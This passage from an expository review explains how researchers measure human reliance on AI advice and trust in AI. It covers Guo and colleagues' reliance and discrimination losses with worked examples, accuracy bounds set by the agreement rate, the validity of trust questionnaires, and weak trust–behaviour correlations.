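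Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, because comparing accuracy would not reveal it. It is less clear whether the shift did harm. Participants without help were very reluctant to say "present" (a *c* of about 1.2), so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. In a search for criminal suspects, more readiness to see a match means more false accusations, but in screening for disease it may be an improvement. Benk and Miller also say that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they base this on differences in prior knowledge among lay participants, so it is weak evidence about professionals.

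### The framework of Guo and colleagues

Sensitivity describes how well people told good advice from bad, but not how well they could have done with the information they had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this by calculating the score of an ideal user, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each source is right in such circumstances, and picks one of the two answers.

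To apply this to the 100-case example, suppose that the cases are scans and that some of them are sharp and others blurred. The 30 disagreements divide like this:

| | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp scans | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Blurred scans | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Guo and colleagues then calculate five quantities:

- The **reliance level** is the switch rate, which is 70% for Ruth.
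- The **rational baseline** is the score from always using whichever source is better overall. Here that is the AI, with 80.
- The **rational benchmark** is the ideal user's score. The ideal user follows the AI on sharp scans and the person on blurred ones, and gets 60 + 17 + 9 = 86. This means following the AI in 18 of the 30 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark** is the best score for an ideal user who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. To match Ruth's 21 switches, this user follows the AI on all 18 sharp scans and on 3 of the blurred ones. On those 3 the AI is right 0.75 times on average, and on the other 9 blurred scans the person is right 6.75 times. The score is 60 + 17 + 0.75 + 6.75 = 84.5.
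- The **behavioural performance** is what the real person scored. For Ruth this is 79.

The benchmark is 6 points above the baseline, and Guo and colleagues use this difference as their unit:

- reliance loss = (86 − 84.5) ÷ 6 = 0.25
- discrimination loss = (84.5 − 79) ÷ 6 = 0.92

The reliance loss is what Ruth loses by following the advice too often, and the discrimination loss is what she loses by following it on the wrong scans. The two losses add up to 1.17, which is more than 1 because Ruth scored below the baseline.

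Measuring reliance loss in points, rather than as distance from the ideal reliance level, keeps harmless deviations from looking serious. Each of Ruth's three extra switches would lower the ideal user's expected score by only half a point, because the AI is right on a quarter of the blurred scans and the person on three-quarters. If both were right on half of them, any reliance level between 60% and 100% would be equally good, and there would be no reliance loss. Researchers can also change the scoring, for instance by counting a missed tumour as ten times worse than a false alarm.

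Tom, who also scored 79, gets very different results:

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 70% | 30% |
| Rational benchmark | 86 | 86 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 84.5 | 78 |
| Behavioural performance | 79 | 79 |
| Reliance loss | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.92 | −0.17 |

Ruth and Tom lose the same total, but Ruth loses mostly by choosing the wrong cases and Tom by switching too rarely. Tom's discrimination loss is negative because he did better than an ideal user who switched as rarely. He may have been lucky, since picking 9 of the 18 sharp scans at random would have given him an even chance of avoiding the one where the AI was wrong. He may also have noticed something that the researcher did not record. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a way to measure the information in people's decisions that the recorded signals lack,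 and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends the question to what the person and the AI each leave unused.

Ruth's reliance level is above 60%, so she over-relies by the definitions of Guo and colleagues. But if she lowered it to 60% with the same sensitivity of 0.42, her expected score would fall from 79 to about 78. Unless she learns to use the sharpness of the scan, she would do better to follow nearly all of the AI's advice. Telling her to trust the AI less would therefore be wrong, even though it would be right for an ideal user in her position. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

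A more accurate AI can also leave the ideal user worse off. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's answers on their own from their value when combined with what the person knows. Suppose a new program is right on 82 of the 100 cases, including all 70 that the person gets right. The person can't correct any of its errors, so the baseline and the benchmark are both 82, whereas the ideal user scored 86 with the old program.

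### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three existing experiments. In one of them, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from an AI. Participants accepted more advice and performed better when the AI gave them more information, and they performed best when they saw its verdict together with its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every group they examined, and would also have beaten an ideal user who relied on the AI only as often as the participants did. The full benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so a person could add little. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

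The reanalysis also separated two kinds of help that had seemed to differ only in strength. People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was the better source. This is a little puzzling, since the figure is the same for every review and can't show which verdicts are wrong. Perhaps people compared it with their own confidence and overrode the AI mainly when they felt sure.

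Another reanalysis concerns *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), who gave people LSAT questions and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy further, because they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI.

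Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. If that is right, designers should focus less on adjusting how much people trust the AI overall and more on helping them recognise the questions it gets wrong. The human-AI pairs also performed far below the benchmark, which a comparison with the person alone and the AI alone would not have revealed.

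Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. Participants who answered before seeing the tool's estimate had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that people are better at estimating probabilities than at making yes/no predictions, but the scoring may explain much of this. They scored both kinds of answer as 1 minus the squared error, so someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.75, while someone whose yes/no predictions are right 66% of the time scores 0.66.

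### How much the ideal user knows

Every result above depends on an estimate of what an ideal user could have worked out. The estimate is easy to make when the only cue is whether a scan is sharp, because the researcher can count how often the AI is right on sharp scans and on blurry ones. With hotel reviews or legal questions, every case is different, so no researcher can observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like any given case.

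Guo and colleagues therefore use two estimates. The upper estimate treats each case as unique and the recorded outcome as what the ideal user would have expected. This overfits because the ideal user then knows which answer is correct. The lower estimate groups similar cases with a clustering algorithm and gives the ideal user only the averages for each group. Finer groups bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark but increase the risk of overfitting, so they choose the number of groups by testing the estimate on held-out data.

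The choice changes Ruth's losses:

| What the ideal user knows | Benchmark | Best score at 70% reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how accurate each source is overall | 80 | 77 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Whether the scan is sharp | 86 | 84.5 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Which answer is correct | 90 | 89 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

In the top row the benchmark equals the baseline, so the formulas divide by zero. In the bottom row the ideal user is the perfect judge from the earlier sections, so the objection to scoring by outcome applies again. Ruth loses points for not knowing things that nobody could have known, and those points count as discrimination loss.

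The upper estimate that Guo and colleagues used for their main results probably inflated the discrimination loss on the LSAT questions. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with grouped cases, which makes the overall pattern more believable than its exact size. A more basic problem is that logic questions have no hidden randomness, so an ideal reasoner would simply solve them. It's hard to say what an ideal user of advice could know about such a question without also knowing the answer.

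Dividing the shortfall by the gap between benchmark and baseline inflates the loss when the gap is small. A 3-point shortfall is a loss of 0.5 in the example with scans, but a loss of 3 in an experiment where the ideal user could gain only one point. Researchers who compare experiments should also report the shortfall in points.

The framework also needs the person's own answers. A two-stage experiment records these before showing the advice, but a concurrent one doesn't, so researchers have to substitute other people's unaided answers. Because the ideal user must pick one of two answers, the framework doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where people can do better by compromising between the two. Discrimination loss doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves, which matters for deciding what to teach them.

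### How the agreement rate limits accuracy

Without first answers, the agreement rate and the AI's accuracy still limit what the final accuracy can be. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the range for yes/no decisions. If the AI is right in *p*% of cases, with *p* above 50, and the person's final answers match it in *A*% of cases, then:

- highest possible accuracy = 100 − |*A* − *p*|
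- lowest possible accuracy = |*A* + *p* − 100|

For Ruth, who agrees 91% of the time with an AI that is right 80% of the time, this gives the earlier range of 71% to 89%. A person can reach 100% only by agreeing exactly as often as the AI is right. To beat the AI, a person must agree with it more than 2*p* − 100 percent of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who rejects more than a fifth of its advice will do worse than the AI alone. A person who rejects too little advice could still beat the AI, unless they accept all of it and so only equal it.

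Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate the expected accuracy of somebody who overrides the AI without any idea of when it is wrong, which is *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*), with both rates as fractions. They found that participants in an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) scored close to this accuracy. The AI was right about 67% of the time, and participants agreed with it in 86% to 88% of cases but got only about 61% right. Schoeffer and colleagues call this over-reliance because the participants agreed more often than the AI was right. But like Ruth, these participants would have done better by following the AI more often, and would have scored about 67% by accepting all its advice.

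A person can also lie well above the line without using the advice. Suppose someone never looks at it and is right 70% of the time, while the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The person agrees with the AI in 62% of cases, and at that level of agreement the line gives an accuracy of 57%. The person's higher accuracy comes entirely from knowing the task, though it could be mistaken for skill at spotting the AI's mistakes.

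Small samples can make a pair look complementary by luck. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person overrides it on 3 at random, the final score beats the AI's 18% of the time. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person overrides it on 5 at random, the chance is 31%. A lucky win is more likely when the person overrides the AI on only a few cases, because a few lucky guesses are then enough.

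Schoeffer and colleagues propose a quality score from 0 to 1 that shows where the actual accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible values. For Ruth it is (79 − 71) ÷ (89 − 71) = 0.44. They say that the AI's accuracy does not influence the score, so it can be used to compare studies with different systems. But the expected score for someone who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 55% of the time and the person agrees with it 55% of the time at random, the expected score is 0.45. If both figures are 90%, it is 0.10. A score of 0.3 would be worse than chance in the first study and clearly better than chance in the second, so researchers should also report the chance score.

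## Trust questionnaires

The measures so far score what people decide. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Studies of behaviour often include questionnaires too. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected subjective ratings alongside their objective measures.

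A trust questionnaire, or trust scale, is a set of statements such as "I am confident in the system". People rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers average the ratings into a score. Researchers use several statements because trust has several aspects, and because averaging partly cancels out the quirks of individual statements.

### The scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

The trust scale used most widely in AI research is over 25 years old. Earlier questionnaires about trust in machines took their statements from the researcher's own theory of trust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted to start from what people mean by "trust". Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words related to trust and added more words by describing trust themselves. The researchers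 kept 96 words, and 120 people rated how closely each one related to trust or distrust. Finally, the researchers took 30 of the words rated most closely related, and 30 people each rated the similarity of all 435 pairs.

The researchers then sorted the words into groups by similarity and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups. Some statements fit their groups only loosely. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that contains honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship and love.

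The scale appeared in a journal in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Suppose Ruth, from the 100-case example, fills it in after her last case:

| Statement | Ruth's rating | After reversing |
|---|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 3 | 5 |
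| I am wary of the system | 4 | 4 |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 2 | 6 |
| I am confident in the system | 6 | 6 |
| The system provides security | 4 | 4 |
| The system has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| The system is dependable | 6 | 6 |
| The system is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| I can trust the system | 5 | 5 |
| I am familiar with the system | 3 | 3 |

The first five statements express distrust, so a high rating on them means low trust. To get a single score, some researchers reverse these five by subtracting each rating from 8, and then average all 12. Ruth's score is 62 ÷ 12 = 5.2. Others leave the ratings as they are and report two scores, which gives Ruth a distrust score of 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 and a trust score of 34 ÷ 7 = 4.9.

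Jian and colleagues' scale is widely used, but it was developed on limited evidence. Separate participants rated words for trust in general, trust between people and trust in machines, so the groups of words for machines are based on similarity ratings from only 10 people. Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still needed validating, and suggested letting a system's performance decline and checking that people both use it less and rate it lower. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, gave the scale 46% on a 13-point checklist. It lost points because the original paper does not define trust and reports no test of reliability or validity. The reviewers also found it unclear whether anybody had tested the finished statements, since participants had only rated single words.

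### What the scales ask about

Some of the 12 statements are about whether the system works ("dependable"), others are about its honesty ("deceptive") or the user's feelings ("wary"), and one is only about how well the user knows the system. None is about what the user intends to do.

Later questionnaires cover different aspects of trust. Madsen and Gregor (2000) divided trust in a computer adviser into five parts: reliability, technical competence, how well the user understands the adviser, faith in it, and personal attachment to it. Körber's 2019 scale also includes the intentions of the system's developers and the person's general readiness to trust machines. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives Körber's scale a score of 62% and quotes its definition of trust, which includes a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, whether or not the user can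 monitor it. Lee and See treated that willingness as separate from trust.

Hoffman and colleagues (2023) assembled eight statements for AI from existing scales, including the 12-item scale. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cuts the 12 items to three for repeated use. A scale by Adams and colleagues (2003) has only two questions. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), one is about trust and the other is about whether the user would follow the machine's advice.

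| Instrument | Items | Mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 2 | Trust, intention to follow advice |
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Dependability, honesty, confidence, wariness, familiarity |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Competence, reliability, understanding, faith, attachment |
| Körber | 19 | Competence, predictability, familiarity, developers' intentions, general readiness to trust, trust itself |
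| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | Predictability, reliability, speed, confidence, wariness, liking |
| McGrath and colleagues | 3 | Confidence, reliability, trust |

The choice of questionnaire affects the results. Someone who thinks a program is competent but distrusts the company behind it will score lower on Körber's scale than on the three-item one. Someone who uses the program because their employer insists may say they would follow its advice but still feel wary of it.

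Many studies use a single question such as "How much do you trust the AI?". It is quick enough to repeat after every case, so researchers can see how trust falls after an error and whether it recovers. A twelve-statement scale would interrupt the task, so researchers usually give it only at the end. But with only one question, odd wording directly affects the score, and researchers often invent their own question, which makes studies hard to compare.

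### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and its validity. A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability here describes the questionnaire, not how often the AI is right. For example, three statements about how polite a chatbot is could be very reliable, since anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the others, but useless as a measure of trust.

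The usual figure for reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly the answers to different statements go together. If all *k* statements vary equally and their average correlation is *r*, then:

- alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, the 12-item scale had an alpha of 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.57 between items. The three-item form reached 0.97 in later studies. With only three items, an alpha that high requires an average correlation of about 0.92. The short form is therefore rather narrow, because people were answering practically the same question three times.

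A scale can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing. Suppose a scale has two unrelated groups of six statements, and the statements within each group correlate at 0.6 with each other. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.27, but alpha is 0.82, above the 0.80 that Scharowski and colleagues treat as good. McGrath and colleagues cite the high consistency of the 12 items as evidence that the items measure a similar thing. An alpha of 0.94 is too high for two unrelated halves, but two halves that measure different, strongly related things could produce it.

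Validity is harder to test because there is no true trust score to compare with, so researchers check whether scores change as trust should. McGrath and colleagues had 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app, which performed either well or badly. People who read about the better-performing version reported 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations more trust. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen person from the high-performance group scores above one from the low-performance group about nine times in ten. In a second study, another 270 people read about systems with higher or lower integrity, and the differences in trust were similar or larger.

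The scores also correlated with a general tendency to trust machines, although in the first study they did so consistently only for the systems that performed well. They mostly did not correlate with a tendency to trust other people, which is a little surprising because models of trust in technology often include a general disposition to trust without specifying whether it means trust in people or in machines.

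Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. Together with demographics and the other measures, they explained more than 70% of the differences in intention. This is weaker support than it seems because participants had only read about the system, and they rated statements like "I would follow the system's recommendation" straight after the trust scale. A general good or bad impression could have shaped both sets of answers. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are not behaviour.

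The researchers compared the three-item form with the long scale in new samples of 182 and then 180 people, about half of whom got each version. Both versions detected differences in performance and in integrity, although no item in the short form mentions integrity. The short form's link to intentions was about as strong as the long scale's. One reason may be that the researchers had selected the three statements partly by how well they predicted intentions. That choice is sensible for forecasting use, but it makes the measure reflect intention more and attitude less.

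Scharowski and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and one of the two systems worked without fault while the other failed. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The 12-item scale and the scale by Hoffman and colleagues both clearly separated the good systems from the bad ones, and their trust scores correlated at 0.93. Unlike the 12-item scale, Hoffman and colleagues' scale also behaved as a measure of one thing in all four videos, with one small exception.

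### Distrust as a separate dimension

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so one scale can cover both. They based this on a correlation of −0.95 between how strongly people related each of 96 words to trust in machines and to distrust in machines. That correlation is across words, so it shows only that the more closely a word relates to trust, the less it relates to distrust. A person who finds a system dependable may not find it honest. For example, a driver may depend on a navigation app every day and still be suspicious of what it does with her location.

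Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between people's trust and distrust scores. This figure overstates the link because it pools ratings of flawless and failing systems, which push trust and distrust in opposite directions for everybody. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.4 among people who watched the same video. That correlation is probably weak partly because many ratings were near the bottom of the range, which leaves less variation to correlate.

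Treating trust and distrust as two dimensions also fitted the answers better. The one-dimensional version scored 0.157 and the two-dimensional version 0.103 on a common index of misfit, where values below 0.06 count as good. Dropping "I am wary of the system" and "I am familiar with the system" improved the fit, but it was still inadequate for three of the four videos. McGrath and colleagues also found two dimensions, and "wary" belonged partly to each, which is plausible because a careful user can be wary of a system that they trust a good deal.

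The main competing explanation is that the second dimension comes from the wording, since all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements positive. People who skim, misread negative statements or habitually tick high numbers will produce two groups of answers even if they have only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think there are good theoretical reasons for separating trust and distrust. They also cite correlations with emotions. Positive feelings correlated with trust at 0.40 and with distrust at −0.14, and negative feelings correlated with trust at −0.32 and with distrust at 0.46. If distrust were simply trust reversed, the two correlations in each pair should be equal apart from the sign.

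A habit of ticking high or low numbers regardless of the statement could also produce much of this pattern. If it added 0.13 to the correlations with positive feelings, the underlying correlations would be 0.27 and −0.27. If it added 0.07 to those with negative feelings, the underlying correlations would be −0.39 and 0.39. The correlations with feelings therefore do not settle the question. A better test would include positively worded statements about distrust and negatively worded ones about trust, to see whether answers group by meaning or by wording.

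Keeping the two scores separate takes no extra effort, though, and can reveal differences that are lost in a single score. Suppose one person has just met a chatbot and gives every statement a 2. Another trusts it to write poems but knows that it invents references, and averages 5 on the trust statements and 6.2 on the distrust statements. Both have a single score of 3.7, but the first person needs to learn what the chatbot can do, while the second may already understand it quite well.

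### Wording and order

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the original form of the 12-item scale skews towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The skew matters a lot when somebody reads an average of 5 as a sign of high trust, but less when an experiment compares two groups who fill in the same form.

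The scale also puts all five distrust statements first, and reading about deception and harm may well influence later answers. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the scale's wording, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check whether the altered scale still works.

Positively worded questionnaires can also overstate trust, because some people tend to agree with any statement. If somebody marks every answer one point too high, the score on the 12-item scale rises by only 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17, because its seven positive and five reversed statements nearly cancel. The score rises by 0.75 on Hoffman and colleagues' scale, which has one negative statement in eight, and by a full point on the three-item form. Separate trust and distrust scores also rise by a full point each, so reporting them instead of a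 combined score loses much of the protection that reversed statements provide.

### Calibration from a score

Ruth's trust score is 5.2 out of 7, and the AI she worked with is right 80% of the time. Comparing these numbers can't show whether she trusts the AI too much, because the score measures how strongly she agrees with the questionnaire's statements, and a rating of 7 doesn't correspond to an accuracy of 100%.

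Converting a trust score to a percentage requires an arbitrary choice about what the ends of the scale mean. Her score of 5.2 is 70% of the way from 1 to 7. If 1 stands for a program that is always wrong and 7 for one that is always right, she trusts the AI as if it were 70% accurate, which is too little. But on yes/no questions, a program that guesses at random is right half of the time. If 1 stands for 50% accuracy instead, her score corresponds to 85%, which is too much.

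The figures that Scharowski and colleagues report for the chatbot make this concrete. The same people rated each video on several scales, including one for trust in a specific situation:

| Scale | Range | Flawless chatbot | Failing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, trust statements | 1–7 | 4.53 | 1.78 |
| Situational Trust Scale | 1–7 | 5.49 | 2.27 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 1–5 | 3.55 | 1.73 |

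Both scales run from 1 to 7, but a score of 5.2 would be above average for a flawless chatbot on the first and below average on the second. The 4.53 is also not evidence that people trusted the flawless chatbot too little. They had seen it answer only a few very easy questions, so some caution was reasonable.

Researchers have two main ways to compare people's trust in an AI with its accuracy. The more direct is to ask people how many of the next 100 cases the AI will get right, which puts trust and accuracy in the same unit. If Ruth answers 85 and the AI gets 80 right, she overestimates it by 5 points.

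If a program is right 80% of the time, and half of a group estimates its accuracy at 60% and the other half at 100%, the average estimate is correct although everyone is 20 points off. Researchers therefore need to report individual errors too. A person who has seen only 16 cases may also be wrong through bad luck. The program will typically get between 11 and 14 of them right, and someone who saw it get 11 right and answers 70% has judged the evidence well.

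It may also be unclear which accuracy a participant's guess should be compared with. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the program was 86% accurate in general but 50% accurate on the reviews the researchers had picked, so a participant who guessed 86% would have been 36 points too high for those reviews.

Trust depends on what is at stake as well as on how accurate a person believes the AI to be. Someone can correctly estimate that a self-driving car handles 99% of crossings safely and still have good reason not to trust it.

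The other approach is to compare trust scores across systems of known accuracy. Suppose three groups work with programs that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. If their average scores are 4.0, 4.6 and 5.2, trust rises with accuracy. If the scores are 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, people hardly distinguish between the programs, which Lee and See call poor resolution. If the 75% program scores clearly above the 90% one on the same task, trust in at least one of them is badly calibrated. A comparison can therefore expose some failures of calibration, but it can't confirm success, because nobody knows how much trust scores should rise when accuracy rises by 30 points, or whether all three scores are too high.

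The validation studies also provide little evidence that the questionnaires can detect differences of this size, because they compared systems that worked with systems that failed badly, such as a chatbot that said the sky is brown. If scores rise by 0.6 for every 15 points of accuracy, as in the example, the scores of programs that are 80% and 90% accurate would differ by 0.4. With a standard deviation of 1.3, which is typical of the 12-item scale's trust score, a study would need about 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

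Comparing ratings between groups also assumes that people use the scale in the same way, but one person's 4 may be another's 5. Having each person rate every program removes this problem. But it makes the differences between the programs obvious, and people may spread out their ratings because they can tell the researcher expects it.

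## Why stated trust and behaviour diverge

Ruth rated her trust in the AI at 5.2 out of 7 and switched to its answer in 70% of disagreements. If people who report more trust also rely more on the AI, researchers could use a questionnaire instead of recording decisions, which is harder. To find out, many have measured both trust and reliance in the same people and calculated the correlation. A correlation of 0 means trust scores don't help predict reliance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in reliance between people that trust accounts for.

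### How closely trust and reliance correlate

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged 25 correlations between trust and behaviour from research on automation. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person with the higher trust score in a random pair will also rely more on the automation about 55% of the time. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reached the same conclusion in a journal review.

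These researchers say "dependence" for what this field usually calls reliance. For warning systems, they distinguish compliance, which is accepting an alert, from reliance in a narrower sense, which is accepting that all is well when there is no alert. Results in Patton's list vary widely:

| Study in Patton's list | People | Behaviour | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and colleagues (2020) | 360 | Compliance, with less and more automation | 0.30, 0.09 |
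| Huegli and colleagues (2022) | 98 | Compliance | −0.22, −0.03 |
| Huegli and colleagues (2022) | 98 | Reliance, narrow sense | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) | 80 | Reliance, narrow sense | 0.31 |
| Lee and Moray (1992) | 18 | Using the automation | −0.23, −0.18, −0.17 |
| Muir and Moray (1996) | 6 | Using the automation | −0.16, 0.71 |

The highest correlation comes from a study of only six people, but Patton weighted the average, so small studies have little effect on it. Wiczorek and Meyer reported a correlation only for reliance because the one for compliance was not significant, and this omission may have raised the average slightly.

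*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger link for advice from a language model. Its 208 participants saw eight claims, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics", each with the model's verdict and how certain it was. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation, either of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and after all eight they filled in a trust questionnaire. Neither explanation changed how often people used the prediction. Trust correlated at 0.425 with how often people used it, which accounts for 18% of the differences between them. By the same calculation as before, the more trusting of two people would follow the AI more often about 64% of the time.

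That correlation may overstate the link between trust and behaviour, because part of the questionnaire asks what people intend to do. The correlation is therefore partly between what people say they would do and what they have just done. Sun (2026) reprints the study in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and relabels the scores "subjective reliance" because they include these intentions.

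Both versions also report negative correlations between trust and following the AI in each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These can't be right if the overall correlation is 0.425, because the groups did not differ detectably in trust or in how often they followed the AI. The three figures are probably mislabelled correlations between trust and use of the evidence documents, since their average, −0.29, matches the reported correlation between those two.

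Earlier, Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) also reported discrepancies between self-reported trust and behaviour in an online study of AI classifiers with three levels of accuracy.

Trust and behaviour agreed much better in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025). Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from a list of symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The rating was strongly correlated with whether they switched to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

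The study had only 20 doctors per condition. It did not assign trust at random, so less skilled doctors may have both trusted the AI more and needed it more. The results also suggest that trust made doctors more willing to follow advice whether it was right or wrong.

Trust and reliance also tend to move together when the system changes. In the studies Patton reviewed, more reliable automation raised both. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as reliance, although this comparison depends on how one converts a rating and a percentage to the same unit. So researchers can find that a better system increases both trust and reliance, even when the people who trust it most are not those who rely on it most.

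The weak correlations may mean that trust is only one of several influences on behaviour, or that poor measurement hides a stronger effect. Better questionnaires would help only in the second case.

### One score for many cases

A questionnaire usually asks about a system in general, but each decision concerns a particular piece of advice. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They also used it 63% of the time when the model reported high certainty and 47% when it reported low certainty. Each person filled in the questionnaire once, so their score can't account for any of these differences. At best it could predict how many of the eight verdicts they would use.

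Warning systems have a similar problem. The earlier alarm caught every fault but usually sounded for no reason, so an operator should accept its silence and doubt its alerts, and a single trust rating can't describe both. The correlations from Huegli and colleagues are consistent with this, as they are negative for compliance and positive for reliance, but they are small enough that chance could explain much of the pattern. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* distinguishes trust in signals from trust in their absence. If that distinction is right, asking about each should predict the matching behaviour better than a general score does.

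Some kinds of trust may also have little to do with taking advice. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants withdrew their approval of an expert after talking to an AI system. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted this reliance, and only modestly (standardised coefficient of 0.21, *p* = 0.04). Someone who scores high on trust because a chatbot seems warm or honest may be no more likely to follow its advice.

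Researchers could test how much the mismatch between general scores and particular cases matters by asking people both how much they trust the AI and how likely this particular answer is to be right. If the mismatch explains the gap, the second rating should predict switching much better. Srinivasan and Thomason note that researchers have used both kinds of question. They chose the general one, and it predicted behaviour well when they repeated it after every problem, so ordinary questionnaires may fall short partly because people fill them in only once. Rating a particular answer is also close to deciding whether to adopt it. If Ruth says that the AI's answer is 90% likely to be right and then adopts it, we learn little from the match about trust as a separate attitude.

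### Other reasons to follow advice

People compare their trust in an AI with their confidence in themselves, so a doctor may trust a program a good deal and still ignore it because she trusts her own judgement more. Patton's three experiments support this. In a warehouse management task, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. The same relationship appeared when other participants tried to detect hostile ships. In the third experiment, use was associated with changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence ratings.

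Suppose that reliance equals trust minus self-confidence, and that the two are independent and have equal variance. Trust then correlates with reliance at 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71 and accounts for half of the variance in reliance. If people who rate the AI highly also tend to rate themselves highly, with a correlation of 0.5, then trust correlates with reliance at 0.5 and accounts for a quarter of the variance. So trust can look fairly unimportant even when it is half of what drives behaviour. The role of self-confidence is one of the easiest explanations to test, because researchers need only add a question about it. A stronger test would raise or lower people's self-confidence at random, for instance with easy or hard practice questions, and check that reliance changes while trust in the AI stays the same.

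People may also follow advice because checking it takes effort. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do as reasons to rely on it that are separate from trust. Someone busy with three other tasks may accept a recommendation she would otherwise reject. Patton expected heavy workload to raise reliance regardless of trust, but the few experiments that varied workload and measured both gave inconsistent results. In one, a higher load raised trust and compliance but lowered reliance in the narrow sense. In another, it changed neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task less. In a third, people looked at the automated task less and trusted the automation less.

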